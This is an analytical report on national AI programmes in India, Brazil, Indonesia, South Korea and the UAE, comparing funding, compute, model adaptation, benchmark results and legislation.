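Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, with $150 million coming from the Indian IT company HCLTech. *Sarvam AI turns unicorn after raising $234 million in Series B round* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the money is for more computing and for models that specialise in coding, cyber security and autonomous tasks. Nvidia invested another $75 million in August. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that this brought Sarvam's total funding since 2023 to about $349 million. A single training run of 10^26 operations would cost well over half of that at commercial prices.

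On 30 July, Sarvam announced that it was building a model with more than a trillion parameters. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company would train it from scratch in India and that Kumar expected it within six months. Six months from the announcement is the end of January 2027. In mid-November, the company was still promising the model "soon", and on 25 November Krishnan, the IT ministry official, said the government was supporting Sarvam's work on it.

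Training a trillion-parameter model takes less compute than its size suggests, because the compute depends on the number of active parameters. If the model has 33 billion active parameters, like A.X K1, and Sarvam trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the run would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times as much as Sarvam 105B and about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each does a little over twice the work of an H100, they could finish the run in under four weeks, so Sarvam can probably train such a model on time. How good the model is at software engineering will depend more on the reinforcement learning that follows.

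Sarvam wants to expand to 10,000 Blackwell chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. It also has a $1.5 billion data centre partnership with HCLTech in the state of Odisha. Sarvam cannot yet fund projects on that scale from its own revenue, which was ₹451 million (about $4.5 million) in the year to March 2026.

### Token Factory

On 16 November 2026, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on chips in India and charges customers per token. Six of the eight models were Chinese, according to *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026). They came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The other two were Google's Gemma and Sarvam 105B.

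Many Indians saw this as a retreat, because Sarvam, which the government had chosen to reduce dependence on foreign AI, was now selling it. According to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Raghavan told a conference the day after the launch that India exported data and imported intelligence, as it had once exported cotton and imported cloth, and could become a "digital colony". He was warning against renting foreign AI instead of building Indian models, yet most of the models in Token Factory are foreign.

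Sarvam's founders describe Token Factory as a way to pay for research. In Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), Kumar argues that building models takes a lot of capital and that selling tokens makes the business sustainable. The founders also say that private investors paid for all the chips behind the service. Krishnan accepted this. According to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), he told reporters that the ministry saw no misuse of public support, that AI companies need revenue and that government departments use open-weight models themselves. His conclusion rested partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry, and he did not mention an audit. Even if Token Factory uses none of the subsidised chips, having them for training leaves Sarvam with more of its own money to spend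 on the service.

The founders' explanation is believable, up to a point. Sarvam already processes more than 450 billion tokens a day on one of DeepSeek's smaller models. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, this would bring in about $16 million a year, more than three times the company's latest annual revenue. That could pay for many researchers or several training runs the size of Sarvam 105B. But even before subtracting the cost of chips and electricity, it would take 12 years to reach the $200 million needed for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

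Token Factory also provides much of the fallback that India lacked in June. If Washington cuts off an American model again, an Indian bank can switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro on a server in India. But easy switching is also a problem for Sarvam's own models. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes how developers reach every model through one connection and select the one they want. Sarvam advertised its 105B model in July as over five times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, but Token Factory's customers can compare it with DeepSeek and Kimi instead. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model will have to compete for those customers in the same catalogue.

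### Scarce text and departing researchers

India's 22 official languages use 12 scripts, and most have far less text online than English. Much of the available data is hard to use. NVIDIA says Sarvam's engineers cleaned both web pages that mix Hindi and English and poor-quality recordings from Indian phone networks. Sahdev argues that the mission subsidises the wrong thing, because computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, but nobody else will collect and prepare text in India's smaller languages.

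This is a good argument if the aim is a reliable voice service in Odia or Santali, but it is much less persuasive as a plan for keeping pace with the frontier. A developer that waits for cheaper chips stays behind because the frontier keeps moving. Sarvam also found 12 trillion tokens for one model and 16 trillion for the other by combining Indian-language text with code, general web text, mathematics and synthetic data, and more Odia text would not have improved its score at fixing software.

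Speech could supply some of the missing text. Sarvam's systems transcribe more than 500,000 hours of audio a month. At 9,000 words an hour and two tokens a word, this is about 0.1 trillion tokens a year, less than 1% of what Sarvam 105B was trained on. Customers may also not let the company use it. Foreign developers have far more Indian users to collect data from. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, and Gemini had 229 million.

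Another approach is to get more out of existing text. On 26 November, Krishnan launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams the mission selected. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes how Chariot's developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. Related words in different scripts then have similar spellings, so training on text in one language helps the model learn another. Chariot reports that this improves performance in Indian languages by 5–8% for the same amount of computing. The launch statement doesn't give the model's size or its scores on standard tests, so the model can't be compared with Sarvam 105B. The mission also supports BharatGen, an academic consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay,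 which builds multilingual models.

A shortage of researchers is harder to fix with a subsidy than a shortage of chips. Many AI researchers educated in India build their careers in the United States, where the leading laboratories can offer them more money and far more chips. Sarvam has started to look for expertise abroad. In July, it appointed Devendra Singh Chaplot, previously of Mistral, to advise on its largest models, and announced an office in San Francisco. Sarvam described the office as part of its global expansion, but the office should also help it hire Indians who don't plan to move home.

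The mission does little to persuade younger researchers to stay. They received 0.8% of the computing subsidy, or ₹101 million (about $1 million) nationwide. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan note that some received ₹18, enough to cover the government's share of about 20 minutes on a single H100.

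## Brazil's national AI plan and AI legislation

The announced budget for Brazil's AI plan is about four times that of India's. The government launched the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) in July 2024 with R$23.03 billion, or about $4 billion, for 2024 to 2028. Little of this is for training models. The science ministry's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024) assigns R$13.79 billion, or 60%, to innovation in businesses. Of that, R$9.1 billion is for one action, AI for the goals of Brazil's industrial policy, according to a list on gov.br, the federal government's website. Infrastructure and development, the category that includes computing and models, gets R$5.79 billion, a quarter of the total.

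More than half of the plan's money (R$12.72 billion) is credit. Loans suit manufacturers that expect AI to cut their costs, but are a poor way to fund a laboratory whose first models may earn nothing. Another R$5.57 billion comes as grants from the national science fund, and R$2.9 billion depends on each year's federal budget. Only R$1.06 billion (about $190 million) is expected to come from private companies, a little over half of what Sarvam has raised.

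### A supercomputer without a supplier

The plan's best-known project is a supercomputer for training and running large models. The original aim was for it to be among the world's five most powerful, according to *Final Version*, a notice from LNCC, the national scientific computing laboratory in charge of the project. By August 2026, the aim was the top ten, according to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*.

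Other parts of the plan also changed. On 12 August, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva wanted two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. On 20 August, he announced a package that included about R$1 billion for a supercomputer in Macaíba, in the north-east, and a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) lists more than R$1.3 billion for other advanced computing and chip development.

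Nobody has won the contract yet. The foundation handling the purchase postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, then suspended it on 29 October to revise the specifications. Bidders will get 35 working days once the foundation republishes the tender, which pushes the choice of supplier into 2027 (Queiroz, 2026, *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*). The winner may then take up to 520 days to deliver, so the machine could arrive in 2028 or 2029.

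One revision cut the weight of price in a bid's score from 30% to 10%, and production in Brazil now counts for 20%. The tender gives technological sovereignty as a main reason for the purchase, but Queiroz objects that a supplier can meet the production rules while foreign manufacturers still control the AI chips.

The tender is worth R$959 million, about $170 million. At the $40,000 per H200 assumed earlier, that would buy at most 4,200 chips, roughly the number Sarvam used. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would again take almost two years, even if the universities, public bodies and companies entitled to use the machine ran nothing else on it. If compute requirements keep falling sixfold a year, these chips could train an equally capable model in under three weeks by the end of 2028, but that model would only match one from two years earlier. Newer chips would make the machine faster than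 this estimate, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

American export controls add another risk. A supplier of American chips may now need a licence under the rule of 19 November. A Chinese supplier wouldn't need one for Huawei's chips, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could breach American export rules.

Smaller projects have moved faster. LNCC upgraded its supercomputer, Santos Dumont, in 2025, although AI developers share it with scientists from many other fields. The government has committed R$93 million to AI research institutes over the five years to August 2030, according to a record on Transferegov, its system for such transfers.

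### Portuguese models built on foreign ones

Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, trained Brazil's strongest documented model, Sabiá-4, on Google's own AI chips in Google's cloud, without needing a national supercomputer. It introduced the model in February 2026 and hasn't disclosed its size. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) says that Maritaca adapted "a general-purpose base model", which the report does not name, by continuing its training on Portuguese text and Brazilian law. Maritaca then taught the model to handle longer documents, trained it on examples of chat, code, legal work and tool use, and adjusted its answers to human preferences.

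The company has worked this way from the start. It built the first Sabiá models, which had up to 65 billion parameters, on two open models, Meta's Llama and GPT-J, according to *PoETa v2* (2025), a study of how to test models in Portuguese.

Maritaca compared Sabiá-4 with leading foreign models on tests in Portuguese. The two legal writing tests are scored out of 10. The conversation score is the share of comparisons a model wins against OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and the other scores are percentages.

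| Test | Sabiá-4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 (high) | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal writing, bar exam | 7.49 | 7.30 | 8.73 | 8.90 | 6.62 |
| Legal writing, judges' exam | 5.08 | 5.55 | 6.99 | 7.48 | 4.49 |
| Knowledge of federal laws | 97.4 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 59.1 |
| Tasks with tools and web search | 72.2 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 90.1 | 77.3 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 86.6 | 86.1 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
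| Following instructions | 82.0 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| Conversation | 53.8 | 50.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 56.9 |

Sabiá-4 beats every other model tested on knowledge of federal laws. In that test, models identify which law an excerpt comes from, or which excerpt belongs to a given law. This favors models trained on the statutes, and Maritaca had trained Sabiá-4 on a large collection of Brazilian legal text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better on the harder task of drafting documents as a lawyer or a judge would.

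Across the seven tests, Sabiá-4 performs about as well as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier and which was not the best model even then. Sabiá-4 therefore probably trailed the frontier in Portuguese by around a year when it came out, and by December 2026 GPT-4.1 was 20 months old. The comparison has no separate test of mathematics or software engineering. In *Sabiá-2*, Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues (2024) had named mathematics and coding as the skills their models most needed to improve.

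Sabiá-4 beat Kimi K2 Thinking, a widely used Chinese open-weight model, on the exams and both legal writing tests. For a Brazilian court that wants a cheap model for routine drafting, that could matter more than how far Sabiá-4 trails Gemini.

The other Brazilian models are smaller or less well documented. Gaia, from a research centre at the Federal University of Goiás, is a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Amazônia IA comes from the startup WideLabs, which used Oracle's cloud and Nvidia's chips. SoberanIA began as a project of the state government of Piauí, which wants a Portuguese model for public services. WideLabs and Piauí have both promoted their models as sovereign AI, but there is too little detail about either model to rank it against Sabiá-4 or a foreign model. The Brazilian researcher Nicholas Kluge Corrêa led a project to train the Tucano models from scratch in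 Portuguese, but the project was at the University of Bonn in Germany, and the largest of the original models has only 2.4 billion parameters.

Adapting an existing model is popular because it is cheap. Curió 7B is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further trained on about 100 billion Portuguese tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the additional training required 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which takes under 3,000 H100-hours and costs around $9,000 at commercial prices. Meta had already trained the original on 20 times as many tokens. A company that adapts models can also switch to a better base model whenever one appears, so how far it lags behind the frontier depends mostly on how good the latest open-weight models are and whether foreign developers keep publishing them.

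Latam-GPT, the regional model, works the same way. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched it in February 2026 as an adaptation of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Brazil has mainly provided data and expertise. Institutions across Latin America supplied text, and in a 2025 count Brazil had contributed the most documents of any country, about a quarter of the total. The first version cost about $550,000, less than the estimated cost of Sarvam 105B's pretraining run, so it is unlikely to compete with the leading models. Its text collection may be worth more than the model, because developers can reuse it with each new base model.

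### Who would use the data centres?

Brazil gets close to nine-tenths of its electricity from renewable sources, and wind and solar farms in the north-east sometimes have to switch off because the grid can't carry all their power. This makes the country attractive for data centres, but cheap electricity lowers the cost of training only a little. A chip that draws two kilowatts all year uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,050 a year, or $5,250 over five years. Halving the price of power would save about $2,600 over those five years, while a 20% tax on the chip and its share of the server, which together cost $40,000, would add $8,000.

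Taxes on imported equipment therefore matter more than power prices, and the government designed Redata, a special tax regime for data centres, to remove those taxes. A provisional measure of September 2025 suspended federal taxes on equipment, including import duty where no Brazilian equivalent existed. In return, companies had to use clean power, invest in Brazilian research and generally reserve at least 10% of their computing capacity for the domestic market. Provisional measures lapse unless Congress turns them into law, and this one lapsed in February 2026. In June, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the AI bill, was still asking for priority for a separate bill on data-centre incentives, which he refused to fold into his own (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*).

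The 10% rule suggests that the government expects customers abroad to use much of the data centres' capacity, since up to 90% could serve them. TikTok has chosen an export zone in the state of Ceará for its planned data centre. Even so, 10% could be a lot by Brazilian standards. A 100-megawatt site has room for about 50,000 chips at two kilowatts each, so its domestic share would be about 5,000, more than the supercomputer is likely to have. But the rule does not reserve those chips for training, and banks and retailers could outbid a laboratory for them.

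Brazil's researchers are a strength, but few work at companies that build models. Only nine people wrote the Sabiá-4 report, two of them from Jusbrasil, a legal information company. The PBIA sets aside R$600 million to keep AI specialists in Brazil, far more than the roughly $1 million that India's computing subsidy gives its researchers and students. But a salary alone may not keep someone who wants to train large models if the chips won't arrive until 2028.

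### The AI bill

The Senate passed Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 by a unanimous vote (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). The bill bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones, such as hiring or decisions about public benefits. Under the Senate's text, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm, would have to test for foreseeable risks before release and document any that remain. They would also have to publish a summary of the training data. Fines could reach R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation.

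The bill would also require AI developers to pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). This could be harder on Maritaca than on Google, because Maritaca's main advantage is its Portuguese text and it has far less revenue to pay for that text.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, ever since. In June, Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with senators before holding a vote, because the Senate has to vote again if the Chamber amends the bill. By July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported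 that the bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

Lula won re-election, but the Congress that takes office in February 2027 will be further to the right. The Bolsonaro family's Liberal Party will be the largest in both houses. Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, expect any regulation of technology to become extremely difficult. The AI bill may therefore have to be weaker to pass.

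Industry had already won changes in the Senate. Shortly before the 2024 vote, senators removed algorithms that recommend social media posts from the list of high-risk systems, as the platforms and their allies wanted. Brazilian industry also lobbied for lighter duties, because the high-risk rules would apply to any bank or manufacturer that uses AI for a high-risk purpose, even if another company built the model.

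The effect of American pressure on the AI bill is harder to see. Washington opened a trade investigation into Brazil in July 2025 that covers digital trade, but the clearest recent target of American pressure is a different bill, which would put companies such as Meta, Amazon and Alphabet under special antitrust rules. On 1 December, Mann's *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) described growing American trade pressure. The Chamber of Deputies passed that bill within days, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026), and the Senate votes next. If the same deputies were willing to defy American pressure on antitrust, that pressure can't be the whole reason the AI bill is stuck.

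Brazil has few AI developers, which probably made strict duties on general-purpose models easier to propose. Foreign companies would bear most of the cost, and the musicians and journalists who want payment are Brazilian voters. France had more to lose in 2023, when it tried to soften the European Union's rules for such models with Mistral in mind. No Brazilian developer had comparable influence over Brazil's Senate.

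But Brazil might have written a strict bill anyway. It passed a law on internet users' rights in 2014 and a data protection law modelled on Europe's in 2018, and the AI bill continues that tradition. The lack of developers also didn't prevent opposition from companies that use AI, which are far more numerous. The PBIA could strengthen that opposition, since most of its money goes to businesses that adopt AI and would have to comply with the high-risk rules.

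## Indonesia adapts open models made abroad

Indonesia's best-known language model, Sahabat-AI, was adapted from an American one. It is a family of open-weight models from GoTo, a ride-hailing and delivery company, and Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the country's second-largest mobile operator. GoTo released the first versions in November 2024. Both companies are private, although the government still holds 9.6% of Indosat, which it once owned, as Gordon (2026) notes in *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages*. Maritaca in Brazil also adapts foreign models, but it doesn't name the base of its latest one. GoTo and its Singaporean partner have published enough to follow the adaptation from start to finish.

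### How the adaptation works

A developer first needs a base model that already handles the target languages, that its users can afford to run, and whose licence allows changes. The 9-billion-parameter version of Sahabat-AI is built on Google's Gemma 2. The 70-billion-parameter version, launched in June 2025, is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Featherless AI's *Llama Sahabat AI v2 70B IT* (2025).

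GoTo describes its models as built on SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network), a family of models from AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. So Meta trained the 70B model, AI Singapore improved it in the region's languages, and GoTo specialised it for Indonesia.

AI Singapore and GoTo both adapted open models partly through continued pretraining, which means training the model further on new text in the same way it was first trained. Using only Indonesian text would make the model worse at things it could already do, such as coding. That is presumably why AI Singapore used a mixture for the third generation of SEA-LION, with 200 billion tokens split between regional languages (55%), English (25%) and code (20%), according to the paper *SEA-LION*. GoTo then continued the training with Indonesian material. Its partners include the University of Indonesia, Gadjah Mada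 University and several media groups, Gizmologi reports.

At this point the model can continue a text but isn't very good at answering requests. Developers teach it to answer by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good responses. For the 9B model, GoTo used about 448,000 pairs in Indonesian, 98,000 in Sundanese, 96,000 in Javanese and 129,000 in English. Javanese has roughly twice as many native speakers as Sundanese, so the mix probably reflects what GoTo could collect or write rather than who would use the model. GoTo also trains its models on pairs of answers to prefer the better one.

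The last step is testing in the local languages, which takes more than translating an English test. For its SEA-HELM test suite, AI Singapore had linguists and native speakers select English questions and adapt them so that they still made sense. A model that replies in the wrong language fails the instruction-following test, even if it does the task correctly. The conversation test is less convincing because, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judges each answer against one of its own. Models used as judges often favour their own style, so this test may understate how good the regional models are.

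Few results have been published for Sahabat-AI. NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* gives the 9B model an overall score of 62.6%, apparently compared with 61.4% for the unmodified Gemma 2. The gain is small for so much work, though gains in Javanese or Sundanese could be larger than the overall score shows. When the 70B model came out, GoTo's chief executive, Patrick Walujo, called it the best open model in Indonesian, ahead of Gemma, Llama and Chinese models. *Indonesia Launches Advanced Local AI Model ‘Sahabat AI’* (Raidi, 2025) reports his claim without any scores.

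The 70B model added Balinese and Batak to the three local languages already covered. GoTo uses it to interpret searches on its food delivery service, GoFood. According to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*, more searches now end in an order. That may be better evidence of the model's value than one point on a test, but GoTo gave no figure for the increase either.

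### What it costs

A later SEA-LION model lets us directly compare adapting a model with training one from scratch. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. To make the SEA-LION version, AI Singapore trained it on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). The estimates below use the same formula, chip speed and rental price as the earlier ones.

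| | Original pretraining | Continued pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 36 trillion | 100 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| H100-hours | 4.8 million | 13,000 |
| Cost | $14.4 million | $40,000 |

Adaptation is 360 times cheaper, and a hundred H100s could finish it in under six days. Adapting larger models is still affordable. *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B* reports that AI Singapore trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 200 billion more tokens, and that training would cost around $175,000. *Llama3.1 70B CPT SEA-LIONv3 Instruct*, also from AI Singapore, reports that fine-tuning the resulting model on instructions took about 3,200 H100-hours, which adds less than $10,000.

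These figures cover only the final training runs. Singapore's programme for SEA-LION and a second national model, MERaLiON, has a budget of S$70 million (about $54 million), according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. Most of that presumably goes to people, data and experiments. GoTo gets much of the benefit without paying for it, because AI Singapore publishes its models.

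Indonesia could probably afford to train a model like Qwen3-32B from scratch. The run would cost $14.4 million, less than 5% of Indosat's 2025 profit of $320 million. But Indosat would also need 36 trillion tokens of training data and people who had trained such a model before, and the result would be similar to a model that Alibaba already offers for free.

### Singapore switches to a Chinese base

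The third generation of SEA-LION was based on two American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. In November 2025, AI Singapore released a fourth-generation version based on Qwen3-32B, with technical help from Alibaba, and TechNode reported that the national programme had dropped Meta's models. The programme still uses an American model, Google's Gemma 3, for another fourth-generation version. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that the Gemma version ranks first for Tamil and Filipino on the SEA-HELM leaderboard. Alibaba Cloud reports that the Qwen version ranks first overall among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. Both companies are promoting their own models, but the results they cite come from AI Singapore's tests.

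The May 2026 version relies even more on Alibaba, which supplied both the base model and the teacher. AI Singapore started with Qwen3.6-27B and distilled a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters into it. In this form of distillation, the smaller model learns to match the probabilities that the larger one gives to each possible next token, rather than just copying its answers. Developers of closed models rarely reveal those probabilities in full, so AI Singapore needed a large model with published weights. After the distillation, it merged several sets of parameters into one model.

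Sahabat-AI's documented base models are American, but the model GoTo released in October 2026 may have a Chinese one. It has 27 billion parameters and covers Indonesian and four regional languages. The summary in The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026) doesn't name the base model. The size doesn't identify it either, because China's Qwen3.6 and America's Gemma 3 both come in a 27-billion-parameter version. If GoTo still starts from SEA-LION, it could have switched to a Chinese base just by using the latest SEA-LION version.

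AI Singapore could change supplier this easily because its regional text, instruction pairs and tests work with any base model, and repeating the continued pretraining costs little. It also got better licence terms. Meta's licence requires developers to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they adapt and distribute, so the 70B model's official name is Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT. AI Singapore published its latest Qwen version under the MIT licence, which requires little more than a copyright notice.

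So Singapore and Indonesia depend less on Meta or Alibaba than on someone continuing to give away good models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, warns that the supply of these models may be shrinking. Meta's AI chief said its Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled that it may also publish less. But in August 2026 Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer (Jumali 2026, *Muse Glimmer*). It has 30 billion parameters, about the size of the models AI Singapore and GoTo now use. The supply would stop completely only if American and Chinese companies stopped releasing open models at about the same time.

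### Plans, money and chips

The Indonesian government has announced large ambitions for AI but has disclosed little funding for models. *Indonesia Bidik Jadi Pusat Pertumbuhan Ekosistem AI di Kawasan* (Nuraini, July 2026) reported that the government wanted to make the country a regional centre of AI growth through a national roadmap, training and digital infrastructure. The communications ministry's August 2025 white paper on the roadmap had proposed a sovereign AI fund, to be set up between 2027 and 2029 and run mainly by Danantara, the sovereign wealth fund, but gave no amount.

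Danantara's plans favour infrastructure and the use of AI over building models. Antara News' *Danantara prioritizes critical minerals, downstreaming and AI for 2027* (2026) lists digital infrastructure among Danantara's three investment priorities. Antara News' *Danantara to drive AI adoption across state-owned enterprises* (2026) reports that Danantara also intends to spread AI through state-owned companies in the third year of a five-year plan. On 3 December, the ministry was still exploring joint investments between Danantara and foreign partners in data centres, networks and AI, according to Prayoga's *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini* (2026), which mentions no sum.

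A fund that has to make a profit has good reason to prefer data centres. Asthana (2026), in *Danantara favours domestic investments as AI drives digital infrastructure demand*, reports that Danantara sees double-digit dollar returns in digital infrastructure. Sahabat-AI offers no comparable return. When Vikram Sinha, Indosat's chief executive, spoke to Gordon about asking his team to make a business case for it, he said, "They don't know how." He expects one to emerge, and for now describes Sahabat-AI as a platform for Indonesian startups. That makes it closer to a public service, which would normally be funded by grants rather than investors.

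Indosat's spending is the most visible so far. It runs a cluster of H100s for customers in banking and mining, and supplied the computing for Sahabat-AI. It has yet to carry out most of its larger plans. In August 2026, Indosat launched a business called Zankore, which aims for one gigawatt of Nvidia computing capacity, according to a sponsored article in The Jakarta Post, *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). At Jensen Huang's price of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that would cost 15 to 18 times Indosat's 2025 revenue, so foreign partners would have to pay for nearly all of it. Sinha said in April that Indosat had approval for close to 800 megawatts of power, but it would still need money for the chips. Analysts expect Indosat's AI business to contribute materially to profit in 2027–2028 at the earliest, according to Soenarso's *Masa Pembuktian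 Bisnis AI ISAT Diramal Baru Mulai 2027, Ini Indikator Kuncinya* (2026).

Zankore also needs American permission, because the export rule of 19 November covers Indonesia. Indosat's main owners are Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong, so it would not qualify for the rule's exemption for American companies. The Hong Kong owner could attract extra scrutiny from officials who worry about chips reaching China. Meutya Hafid, the communications minister, says her ministry is preparing a response to the rule. The rule affects adapting open models much less, because a hundred chips are enough and Indonesian companies can use ones they already have or rent time on chips abroad.

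### What Indonesia gets for its money

CNAS finds that for most governments, sovereignty over models means being able to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company's service or licence terms. It doesn't require building everything themselves. Adapting an open model gives them most of this. Sahabat-AI's 70B model runs on two H100s, which would cost about $53,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour. If Washington cut off access to hosted American models again, GoFood's search would keep working. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states that cannot train frontier models can still have some kinds of sovereignty, including control over inference.

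Local hosting also keeps sensitive data in the country. Bappenas, the national planning ministry, runs a language model internally for this reason, according to Liputan6's *Demi Kedaulatan Data, Bappenas Pakai AI Internal untuk Perencanaan* (2026). Lintasarta, an Indosat subsidiary, sells companies a similar service that includes AI models and the infrastructure to run them, as Suheriadi (2026) reports in *Perkuat Kedaulatan Ekosistem AI Nasional, Lintasarta Hadirkan Deka LLM*. Neither needs a locally adapted model to protect data, since an unmodified Qwen or Gemma would keep it just as safe. Adaptation improves a model's Indonesian, Javanese or Sundanese, but that advantage shrinks as base models learn more languages. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects before AI Singapore adapted it.

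Training on a hundred billion tokens of regional text will not make a mediocre model good at programming. Distillation can raise a small model's general ability, but only towards that of its teacher. Llama 3.1 70B was already behind the best closed models when Meta released it in July 2024, more than ten months before the 70B Sahabat-AI came out. Sahabat-AI was therefore almost certainly more than a year behind the frontier at launch. Indosat offers phone customers Google's Gemini rather than relying on Sahabat-AI to attract them, through a partnership that Sinha expects to raise revenue per user.

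Adapting a model also gives a country no say in how the original developer made it safe. Alibaba chose Qwen's training data, decided which requests it should refuse and tested the results before AI Singapore downloaded it. Further training can weaken those safeguards, and AI Singapore states that its May 2026 model "has not been aligned for safety" and that developers should align it themselves. An Indonesian hospital or ministry that adopts the model would have to find people able to do that work.

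## South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, the strongest national programmes

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have come closer to the frontier than India, Brazil or Indonesia. In August 2026, Motif 3, an open-weight model from the Korean startup Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from about ten benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that no model from outside the United States and China had scored higher. Three weeks later, K2 Horizon, from a state university in Abu Dhabi, also scored 47. The best American models scored just over 60.

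Both countries started with advantages that the other three lack. South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Abu Dhabi has oil money and, since late 2025, American permission to buy chips on a large scale.

### South Korea's elimination contest

The Korean government announced its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the science ministry chose five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained. It wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones.

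*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's budget for the contest at about $350 million. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, that all five teams could use. It also offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

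The remaining teams get more chips as others drop out. The ministry supplied each team with about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 per team for the second half. If a B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100, 1,000 of them would need about three and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### What counts as training from scratch

Teams had to design and pretrain their models in South Korea, according to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*. This rule led to two disputes in January 2026. In one, the head of another startup, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of adapting a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, because some of the two models' parameters were very similar. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised. The similarity was weak evidence because these parameters only rescale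 signals inside the network and developers usually start them all at one, so unrelated models can look alike.

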